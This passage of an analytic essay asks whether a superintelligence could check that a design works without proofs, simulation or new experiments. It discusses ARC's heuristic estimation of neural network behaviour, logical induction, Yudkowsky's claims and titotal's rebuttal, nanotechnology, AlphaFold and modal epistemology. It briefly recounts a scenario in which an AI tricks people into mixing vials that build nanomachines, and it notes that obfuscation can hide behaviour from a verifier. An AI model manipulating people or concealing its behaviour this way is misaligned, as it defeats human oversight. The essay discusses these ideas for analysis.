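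A more serious failure concerns the equation *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. Fermat's last theorem states that it has no solutions when *n* is greater than 2. The heuristic treats "this number is a sum of two *n*th powers" and "this number is an *n*th power" as independent. It gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for *n* = 4 and far smaller chances for larger *n*, which agrees well with the theorem. But for *n* = 3, the expected number of solutions grows without limit, though very slowly, so the heuristic predicts a solution with probability 1 even though none exists.

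A search could have raised some suspicion, since the heuristic predicts about three solutions for *n* = 3 with *a* and *b* up to a million, and the chance of finding none is then about 5%. There are no solutions because of a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, mathematicians can show that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. This changes the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the original estimate allowed for chance but not for a connection that nobody had noticed.

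"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes looking for an algorithm that takes a question and a set of arguments and returns a sensible estimate. It lists six properties the algorithm should have, including that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates, and that irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate. The paper identifies no algorithm with all six. Assuming independence can give wrong estimates even for small circuits. For one circuit with three inputs, treating all the parts as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that it outputs 1. The true probability is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because two of the parts share an input.

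Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. If *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them, the estimate for *A* + *B* + *C* is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true total is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which valid arguments to present can therefore usually make the estimate misleading, which is a serious weakness when that person is also selling the design.

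### Estimating what a neural network does without running it

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set the more measurable goal of estimating a neural network's average output by deduction from its internal numbers, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling, the usual method, runs the network on many random inputs and takes the mean of the outputs.

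The possible gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analyst can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of disaster is then 10^(−18). Observing one in random trials would take about 10^18 runs, but a few million runs are enough to estimate the three individual probabilities.

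The Alignment Research Center calls such estimates "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the word. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. In its example, each number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, for the average of all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate starts from 0, because there is no reason to expect more of one score than the other, and adds only the scores that were checked, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

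In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the center's goal for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. A network's weights are random before training. An MLP is a simple network arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with 0.

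The method tracks a probability distribution through the network instead of running individual inputs. The inputs follow bell curves centered on 0, so a first-layer neuron's weighted sum does too, with a standard deviation σ that the weights determine. Calculus gives the neuron's exact average output after ReLU, which is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006σ.

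In later layers, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks *cumulants*, numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. These departures are small in a wide random network because each sum has so many terms. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the width and *K* is the highest order tracked.

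Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*. The proof assumes that each neuron's fixed function is a polynomial, so it does not cover ReLU, but they tested ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. Their method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

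The method did particularly well on rare events. With as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, whereas sampling would usually have found no cases. The researchers still checked the accuracy of their estimates of the average output by comparing them with about 17 billion sample runs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, even where it needs fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has optimized it for real hardware. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on some other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

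Trained networks are much harder, because training creates the kind of connections that the presumption of independence ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest handles lists of two numbers and has 10 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers worked out that it compares the two numbers almost perfectly, but in some cases weights them unequally by about one part in 2^11. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

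They more or less understood a 32-parameter network for lists of three, and their estimate of its accuracy roughly matched sampling. They could not do the same for a 432-parameter network for lists of ten, which is 95.3% accurate. They found that several of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or the largest apart from one entry, but they could not use this to estimate its accuracy well. The center would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, even though large language models have billions of parameters.

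Hilton (2025) reported in *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Some of the methods tested also ran the model, so this was only partly a success for deduction.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest for better estimation methods, with a prize fund of $100,000. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center acknowledged that its existing methods break down in deeper networks and predicted that the best methods would avoid sampling entirely. The contest, which it ran with AIcrowd, allowed any method. A contestant's write-up from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes an estimator for random networks 16 layers deep that weighted deduction at three quarters and sampling at one quarter,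 and did better than either alone. This is weak evidence against the center's prediction, because the methods behind many other entries are unknown. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant in the first round looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost all of them undocumented.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to prove, including statements about what a program will output. The algorithm works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Another program keeps proving theorems, which settles some of the bets. The traders are all the betting strategies that a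 computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the question on day *n* is whether a very slow program outputs an even number for input *n*, and the price is 50 cents every day. Suppose a quick rule is right nine times out of ten when it predicts "even". A trader who buys a share each time it does so makes an average of 40 cents per share once the answers are known. If prices stayed the same, the profit would grow forever, which the algorithm does not allow. So the price on those days must approach 90 cents, even though nobody has yet run the program on that day's input. Similarly, if no quick rule does better than chance at guessing distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near 10 cents.

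Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if a quick program can list a series of provable statements, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1, even if the proofs take far longer than *n* days to find. But this guarantee covers only the long run, with no date by which prices must be good. A trader can win a limited amount from bad prices without breaking the rule, so the prices of any particular thousand statements could all be badly wrong. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about whether one particular program works. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and its inventors meant it as a theoretical ideal.

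A logical inductor does not evaluate an argument on its merits either. Christiano and colleagues observe that it would not automatically raise its probability for a conjecture when given a good heuristic argument. It would give weight to such arguments only after many of them had led to correct predictions.

### Do they reduce to the familiar methods?

Most of these methods are forms of proof, simulation or the reuse of data from earlier tests. Abstract interpretation goes through a program step by step, as a simulation does, but it tracks sets of values that cover every input, so the result is a proof about every run. The argument against the perpetual motion machine is also a proof, and its premises rest on a long history of experiments. A logical inductor extrapolates from the results of computations already done.

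Heuristic arguments are harder to reduce to proof or simulation. The person reading the circuit assumes, without proof, that the three bits are independent. Only the next step is a theorem, which is that if the bits are independent, they are all 1 with probability 1/8. Wu and colleagues proved how large their method's error is on average over random networks, so their estimates do rest on a proof, although any one network could be an exception. Nobody has a similar theorem for trained networks.

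The skeptic could also call the calculation a simulation. This is fair for the pool table and the MLPs, where the method computes the successive states of a simplified model, but not for the three bits, which have no successive states. Even for the pool table and the MLPs, the simulation cannot establish that the simplification was harmless.

The remaining possibility is that the estimate relies on data from other cases. People trust the presumption of independence partly because it has a good record, and that record is data. Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample of the unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously, and it counts arguments that convinced them, whether or not those arguments are right. A good record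 is a reason to trust the method in general, but the figure of 1/8 does not come from observations of this circuit or any similar one.

Treating things as unrelated because nobody has found a relation between them is one step that does not reduce to proof, simulation or testing, so rhollerith's claim that other methods exist is true in a modest form. But the error this step introduces is limited only by what can be proved separately. If we know only that each of three bits is 1 half of the time, the probability that all three are 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2. By comparison, 10,000 random runs of the circuit would estimate that probability with a standard error of at most 0.005, however the bits are connected. Christiano and colleagues accept that 1,000 random runs of a circuit, all outputting 1, are much more convincing than a heuristic estimate that it nearly always outputs 1, because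 no overlooked connection could overturn that evidence.

A designer who wants to hide something can exploit this. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of two programs a scrambled text came from, provided the two have the same length and behave identically. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reader of a circuit scrambled this way could not efficiently prove that it always outputs 1, even if it does. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem for neural networks by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, but it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case.

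Deduction also needs a description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues could simply specify that theirs followed bell curves. But the Alignment Research Center points out that nobody can deduce how often people will ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it.

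## How far existing data can replace new experiments

A fact about the world, such as how strong a metal is, does not always require a new experiment to learn, because existing measurements may contain the answer. If a very capable reasoner could extract enough from old data, it could verify a new machine without testing anything itself, although its knowledge would still depend on other people's observations.

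### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known claim of this kind in *That Alien Message* (2008). In his story, set in a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to brighten and dim, one change per second, in a pattern that forms a picture-like grid of 4,194,304 bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and more follow. Scientists gradually use the grids to work out the physics of the senders' universe. Much later, they get onto the senders' internet and persuade one of the senders to mix some vials, which produce tiny machines. The humans represent an AI whose builders are the slow-witted alien senders.

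Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent this theory "as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He added that it might guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

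Forming a hypothesis takes much less data than verifying one. A reasoner could include general relativity among its hypotheses without any data, since Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein used it. To verify the theory, the reasoner needs observations that would come out differently if it were false. A webcam video of a falling apple would not be enough, because Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict that the apple will speed up steadily. Einstein's theory also predicts that a clock one metre higher runs faster by about one part in 10^16, but a webcam could not show a difference that small.

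The same thing happens in Yudkowsky's story, where two theories survive years of work on the first grid. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton. A civilization full of Einsteins cannot decide between them until the first 128 bits of the second grid arrive. The scientists also test theories on data they already hold, by showing talented students only the first 32 rows of a grid and checking how well their theories predict the other 224. This exposes theories tailored to fit the whole grid, but it can't separate two theories that predict the hidden rows equally well.

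### What the video leaves out

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He took Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal acknowledged other readings. But it is the version that matters to a designer, who has to know which theory to rely on.

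titotal agreed that the first few frames would teach a reasoner a great deal. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly are enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third can reveal acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 mostly confirms what the first 20 showed.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, two falling apples attract each other, but the effect is too small to see in a video. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the pull between them is about 3 × 10^(−12) newtons. With no other forces, each would move just over a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, or about a fifty-thousandth of the width of a hair. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times too small, apparently because he did not divide by the apple's mass, but his argument still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion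 times harder. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, since the air flowing around two apples could push them slightly together every time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s with a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts, a setup nobody would create by accident.

A reasoner cannot tell from the downward acceleration alone what causes it. titotal suggested that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or that the attraction might depend on some hidden property like electric charge. To explain the fall as Newton did, the reasoner has to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10^25 times as massive as anything in it. Even if masses attract, the force could weaken with the square of the distance or with the cube. Over a drop of one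 metre towards the Earth, the apple's acceleration would rise by three parts in ten million under the square law and five parts in ten million under the cube law.

The spaceship is especially hard to rule out because, under general relativity, nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration within a small enough region. If Einstein was right, a reasoner could study the apple's motion forever and not learn whether the camera was on a planet or in a spaceship.

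At the end of the essay, titotal revealed that he had made his pictures of an apple and some grass with computer graphics programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Some commenters under titotal's essay replied that a picture contains much more than motion. Shadows, colors and the water drops on an apple's skin carry information about light, and Einstein arrived at relativity partly by thinking about light. titotal answered that a webcam reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers per pixel. Others argued that apples, cameras and computers depend on chemistry, which Newton's laws alone don't allow, so their existence is evidence too. titotal answered that a simulated apple needs no chemistry.

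The most interesting reply argued that everyday observations of gravity fit Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, and that a mind fluent in curved geometry might not find Newton's simpler. titotal accepted that Einstein's theory was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, which included a lot about electricity and light, but not that it was the simplest explanation of three frames. The commenter chose not to defend the three-frame claim itself. These replies make it more plausible that a superintelligence would take general relativity seriously early on, but giving a theory a high starting probability does not verify it.

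Yudkowsky has also rejected weak evidence for his own claim. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion from 2009, someone cited a program that had found physical laws in data as support for the claim. A critic pointed out that the program's makers had told it to look for conserved quantities, in a situation they had chosen because that approach would work. Yudkowsky agreed and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

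### Choosing among 1,024 candidates

*That Alien Message* states the theoretical limit. A reasoner cannot expect one bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 possible coatings will survive inside a new engine, and that a designer considers them all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information, since 2^10 = 1,024. A reliable test that shows which half of the remaining coatings contains the right one supplies one bit, so ten such tests are enough. Trying the coatings one at a time would take about 512 trials on average, so a designer can avoid hundreds of experiments by using intelligence to choose better ones.

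It cannot save the last ten unless the information comes from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*) × P(*d* | *h*) / P(*d*).

If every candidate predicts the data equally well, P(*d* | *h*) equals P(*d*) for all of them, so the fraction P(*d* | *h*) / P(*d*) is 1 and each coating keeps its probability of 1/1,024, however long the designer thinks. Adding more data of this kind makes no difference. A one-megabyte photograph of an apple contains 8 million bits, while one of titotal's commenters guessed that the fundamental laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Even a photograph a thousand times larger would not help the designer choose a coating if every coating predicted it equally well.

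Weak evidence can add up. If one theory gives an event a probability of 50% and the true theory gives it 51%, each observation supplies an average of only 0.0003 bits in favor of the true theory. But 35,000 independent observations supply 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. A person reading old records would probably never notice such a small difference, but a superintelligence might. It would still have to rule out the possibility that a faulty instrument produced the extra percentage point.

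A reasoner can also make progress by working out what each hypothesis implies. This may show that old records distinguish between the candidates in a way nobody had noticed, or that the choice between them doesn't matter. *Underdetermination* is the state in which the available data fit several hypotheses that disagree about the design. All of titotal's theories predict that the apple will keep falling the same way, so someone who wants to catch it in a basket does not have this problem. Putting the apple into orbit, however, depends on which theory is right, because if the camera is on a spaceship there may be nothing to orbit.

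### Practice and the structure of the environment

Thane Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023) makes a more general case against the need for practice. A rule of thumb is a claim that an action tends to achieve a goal in a particular environment. Ruthenis argued that the environment's structure and the goal together determine whether the rule is right, so somebody who knows both can work out the rule by thinking. On this view, practice is useful only because it reveals the structure.

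His example is a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and rereads the rules. This person will see almost immediately, without playing any games, that the center is a good opening move. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on two.

Ruthenis is right that practice adds no information for somebody who knows the structure completely. But working out what the structure implies may take too much computing, so an experiment can be worthwhile even for someone who knows all the relevant laws. A tic-tac-toe board can be filled in at most 362,880 different orders, which a computer can search in a moment. The rules of chess are also short, yet nobody has worked out perfect play. The problem is far worse in physics. To describe the 28 electrons of one sodium atom and one chlorine atom in the most direct way, on a grid with only ten points in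 each direction, a computer would have to store 10^(3×28) = 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists can still learn the properties of salt by measuring them.

More often, the structure itself is unknown. Ruthenis conceded that in practice people are not given the rules and have to infer them from outcomes. One commenter called the essay a strawman, since people who stress experience don't think theory is useless, and noted that it gave no example of a major physical technology developed without trials. Another pointed out that a photograph of a pinball table doesn't show how worn the bumpers are, and argued that a superintelligence would not need to play thousands of games on a particular table but would have to play a few or scan it with sensors.

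Ruthenis answered the first critic that engineers could in principle build a rocket that works the first time, without prototypes, by doing small experiments on the physics involved. They don't, because it would usually cost far more. This is a plausible defense of first-trial success, but it still relies on experiments, which would test the physics instead of the rocket.

### Nanotechnology at the first attempt

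An AI with internet access could read about general relativity instead of having to deduce it. The practical dispute is about things nobody has measured yet, and much of it concerns nanotechnology, which here means machines built to the precision of single molecules.

In 2008, Yudkowsky described one way a superintelligence could build advanced machines. It works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order, and pays someone to mix the products or tricks them into doing it. The products assemble themselves into a primitive machine, which builds better machines. The plan works only if the proteins behave as the designer predicted.

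*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that designing nanomachines requires data specific to them, which no amount of unrelated data can replace. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly studied its chips and made them behave predictably. Nobody has nanomachine parts like that. Physicists know the underlying laws but can't use them to calculate the behavior of large molecular systems exactly, so they rely on approximations, which they justify with experiments.

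Commenters answered parts of this well. Density functional theory, a standard approximation, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following all of their interactions, and gives fairly accurate results with a tiny fraction of the computation. Researchers can check an approximation against one that takes more computation, or against old measurements such as how water behaves when heated. A designer can also leave wide margins for error, as bridge builders do. Yudkowsky himself argued that a superintelligence could choose unusual proteins whose folding is especially easy to predict, much as rhollerith replied to the halting theorem that programmers choose which programs to write. This is probably the strongest argument on Yudkowsky's side, because a designer needs only one predictable route, so a skeptic has to show that there are none.

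Every step on that route still has to work. If a design depends on 50 independent predictions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^50, or about 8%. To raise that to 95%, the designer needs to be 99.9% sure of each prediction. One of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested that a plan could include experiments and try many designs in parallel. That would help a great deal, but it would still rely on new experiments, since mixing a hundred vials to find one that works means running a hundred tests.

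An attempt to build with diamond shows how theory can miss the relevant problem. In the 2000s, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and colleagues designed tools to place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the better tool placed the pair successfully in only one attempt out of five. In a later, more detailed set, it succeeded every time. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham then tried to work with real diamond, but after ten months had only a few poor microscope images of the surface. On silicon, the group could restore a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that. The group switched to silicon, leaving open which set of simulations was right. A better reasoner might have foreseen the trouble with the tips from what microscopists already knew. It is harder to say whether it could have settled the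 disagreement between the simulations without an experiment.

### What AlphaFold shows

Ruthenis and Yudkowsky both cited AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Ruthenis reasoned that since AlphaFold largely solved the problem with existing data, those data must already have determined the answer, and people had failed to extract it. He saw no strong reason to expect nanotechnology to be different. Yudkowsky recalled that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He thought the reasoning in *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* would have led to the same wrong prediction.

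Critics responded that AlphaFold still makes significant errors, especially in long loops, and that it did not solve the problem of how proteins interact. Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to know what it does. Proteins are chains of a few standard building blocks, which makes them easier to predict than an arbitrary new machine.

AlphaFold is good evidence that experts can badly underestimate what a body of data contains. But its developers had well over 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had determined by experiment, so they had many examples of exactly what they wanted to predict. There is no such collection for self-replicating nanomachines. People trusted AlphaFold because it did extremely well in a 2020 contest, where the organizers compared its predictions with newly measured shapes that its developers had not seen. Once these new experiments had verified the method,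 biologists could often do without an experiment on the next protein.

### Substitutes for an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. One page of it, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that an AI would sometimes have to wait for results. If a shopping trip consists of two hours on horseback and one hour in the store, a car ten times as fast as the horse makes the trip only 2.5 times as fast. But the page lists six ways for a fast thinker to shorten the wait:

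- Think harder, and realize that earlier observations already contain the answer.
- Find a faster test that is about as reliable.
- Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel.
- Test many things at once and untangle the complicated results afterwards.
- Build devices that do the experiments faster, such as one bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs.
- Take the ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true.

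Only the first and last of these skip the test, and the other four are better ways to experiment. The last is feasible when one device can cover all the guesses, such as a navigation satellite that can keep time with or without a correction for relativity. This gets harder as the number of unknowns grows. Thirty separate yes-or-no questions have 2^30, or about a billion, possible combinations of answers, so ten guesses would cover very few of them. The designer would have to make each part of the device work regardless of the answer to its own question.

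General relativity is the main example of thinking harder. Mercury's closest point to the sun slowly moves around the planet's orbit, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory could not account for all of this movement. Einstein's theory explained the remainder, about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, with no adjustable numbers. Observations of the 1919 eclipse then confirmed that the sun bends starlight by the predicted amount. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, careful thinkers could tell the theory was right without waiting for the eclipse.

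Mercury is an excellent example of using old data to answer a question that nobody was asking when astronomers collected it. The data had another possible explanation, an undiscovered planet near the sun, which astronomers had spent years looking for. The 1919 eclipse was useful because such a planet would not have explained the bending of light. The supplement gives the wait for this test as eight years, which is right only if counted from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction for the bending that was about half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915, when he had the full theory. Good observations of an eclipse between those years would have shown that his published figure was wrong.

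### Data that nobody has

Several people have recently argued that experiments will remain a bottleneck for AI. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, names empirical grounding as one of three gaps that hold back scientific discovery by AI, alongside abstraction and reasoning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke of diminishing returns to intelligence in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, and said that in biology "at some level you just have to interact with the world". Commenters debated his view in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026). One thought it very overconfident, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover with today's data. Another asked why, if the laws of physics fit on a postcard, anyone would in principle need experiments beyond those that establish them. The best answer was that the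 laws don't specify the starting conditions, so a reasoner who knew the laws perfectly would still have to learn what a dog is.

Reed (2026) makes the most forceful version of the argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. AI developers hope to build systems that learn more from each example, but Reed contends that for most tasks the relevant examples do not exist, so this improvement would not help. People have written a lot about how to negotiate or run a company, but he compares learning from such descriptions, rather than from records of people doing the work, to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also does not think simulation can fill the gap, because some facts, such as which products customers prefer, do not exist until people choose.

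Reed is mainly concerned with how AI systems acquire skills, and he admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. For verifying designs, his argument is strongest where success depends on what people will do. The strength of a new alloy, by contrast, follows from how its atoms bond, so old measurements of similar alloys may help predict it even if nobody has made the new one.

Old records can also mislead about causes. *Who's Working On It?*, a survey of companies that let AI control experiments, notes that experiments reveal causation and not just correlation. Suppose that engines with a certain oil fail less often. The oil may protect the engine, or careful owners may prefer that oil. If nobody recorded how careful the owners were, both explanations may fit a million service records equally well. Giving the oil to randomly chosen engines would show whether the oil itself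 reduces failures. The survey adds that an AI would need detailed logs of how physical projects go wrong, not just the results that people record after fixing the problems.

A similar dispute exists about AI research itself, where skeptics hold that nobody can know which methods work without running them. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* replies that thinking can probably replace computing power in this field more than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. It claims only that AI research could need less experimentation, not that it could do without experiments.

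Nobody seems to have counted how often existing data are enough to decide whether a new design will work. A failed prediction does not show that the data were insufficient, because engineers may have overlooked the answer in their records. Successes like Mercury and AlphaFold are easier to recognize, so a list of famous cases probably makes existing data look more sufficient than they are. Existing data are probably most useful when a design combines familiar parts under familiar conditions, and least useful when it depends on a material or an environment that nobody has measured.

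Between these extremes, old data can replace some new tests. If records of similar coatings let the engine designer narrow 1,024 equally likely candidates to eight, they supply seven of the ten bits needed to identify the right one. The designer then needs only three well-chosen tests instead of ten. But if the records fit all eight equally well, even a superintelligence would need the remaining three bits.

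## Whether imagining an unknown method shows that it exists

rhollerith expected a superintelligence to have techniques that need neither proofs nor simulation, and jacob_cannell replied that imagining things does not make them exist. Both remarks are short, and each needs a premise that its author left out.

### The argument and the reply

rhollerith's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The limits of the human mind restrict which verification methods people find.
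2. A superintelligence would have much wider limits.
3. So it would probably find methods that people cannot imagine.
4. Some of these would need neither proof nor simulation.

Step 3 follows only if there are more methods to find. The probability that a superintelligence has a new kind of method equals the probability that one exists, multiplied by the probability that the superintelligence would find it if it exists. Greater intelligence raises only the second probability. If there is a 30% chance that such a method exists, even a perfect searcher has only a 30% chance of finding it. Step 4 needs another premise, because a more powerful mind might find only shorter proofs and simulations that need less computation.

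jacob_cannell may have meant only that rhollerith had given no good reason to believe in these methods. For this he needs the premise that rhollerith relied on imagination alone. That is slightly unfair, since rhollerith also cited research on writing programs together with their proofs. But that is a reason to expect better proofs, not methods that do without them.

If he meant that no such methods exist, he needs much more, such as an impossibility proof or evidence that people would have found one by now. His argument that perfect knowledge of a physical system requires a perfect simulation does not rule out methods that establish a few properties with less certainty.

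### Conceivability and possibility

Philosophers have long argued about whether we can learn what is possible from what we can conceive. In 1739, David Hume called it an established maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He reasoned that since we can form the idea of a golden mountain, such a mountain could exist.

Mathematics has examples of methods that people can imagine but that do not exist, and one of them is a method of verification. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. It is easy to imagine a machine that takes in a formula and prints "yes" or "no". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

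Conceiving of something can mean merely finding no contradiction in it, which philosophers call *negative* conceivability. *Positive* conceivability is more demanding and requires a person to imagine "a specific configuration of objects and properties", as David Chalmers puts it in a passage quoted in Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*. Chalmers also distinguishes what seems conceivable at first from what would still seem so after ideal reflection. Hilbert's procedure seemed conceivable in 1928, but enough reflection exposed a contradiction. rhollerith's unknown techniques are conceivable only in the negative sense, because the commenter did not want to have to imagine what they would be.

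A designer also needs a narrower kind of possibility than most of these philosophers discuss. They usually ask what is *metaphysically* possible, meaning roughly how reality could have been, perhaps with different laws of nature. An object moving at a billion metres per second may be possible in this sense, but the actual laws forbid it because it would be faster than light. A verification method has to work under the actual laws and with a practical amount of computing.

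Stephen Yablo defended conceivability as a guide to possibility in 1993, but set a stricter standard for what counts as conceivable. One must imagine a situation in enough detail that the claim is true in it. Peter van Inwagen accepted this standard in his 1998 paper "Modal Epistemology", but argued that people cannot meet it for things far from ordinary experience.

Van Inwagen's best-known example is a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that light passes through. In a passage quoted in Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, he asks us to picture a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize, thanks those who supported the long search for transparent iron, and holds up something that looks like a chunk of glass. This scene is easy to imagine, but he denies that imagining it amounts to imagining transparent iron. To do that, we would have to imagine the metal's structure in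 about as much detail as a physicist trying to explain superconductivity. Iron is opaque because its electrons absorb and reflect visible light, and nothing in the scene explains why they would no longer do so. As *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) points out, the scene fits equally well with scientists staging a joke ceremony, or with a fraud.

Similarly, imagining a superintelligence that glances at the plans for an engine and correctly announces that it will work doesn't show that it used a new kind of method. It might have simulated the engine in a fraction of a second, remembered tests of a similar one, or guessed. To imagine a new method, we would have to imagine the steps that lead from the plans to the verdict. Anyone who could do that in enough detail would have mostly invented the method.

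van Inwagen does not reject all knowledge of what is possible. He accepts that a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that whatever actually exists is possible. He also accepts the results of logic and mathematics, and what follows from them together with known facts about how the world is put together. A slightly longer bridge of a familiar type is close to ordinary experience in this sense. A new proof technique probably is too, because mathematicians often find them, but a wholly new kind of verification is much further away.

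Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that Yablo's standard depends on treating "it is possible that *p*" as equivalent to "there is a possible world in which *p*", and they think it far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. But after trying a different theory of how people know what is possible, they defend a weaker thesis that still supports van Inwagen's advice to distrust arguments from remote possibilities. *Modal epistemology made concrete* defends conceivability against van Inwagen, partly because philosophers often rely on it to support daring claims. Engineers need it less because they can support such claims by building what they propose.

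### Proving that something exists without finding it

A person may be able to prove that a method exists without being able to describe it in detail. Mathematicians call a proof *non-constructive* if it shows that something exists without producing an example. Paul Erdős published a famous one in 1947.

Take 32 points and draw a link between every two of them. Can we color each link red or blue so that no group of 10 points has all its links in one color? Erdős's argument is to color the links by tossing a fair coin for each:

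- A group of 10 points has 45 links. The chance that they all come out the same color is 2 × (1/2)^45 = 1/2^44, or about one in 17.6 trillion.
- There are 64,512,240 ways to choose 10 points out of 32.
- The average number of one-colored groups is therefore 64,512,240/2^44, or about 0.0000037.

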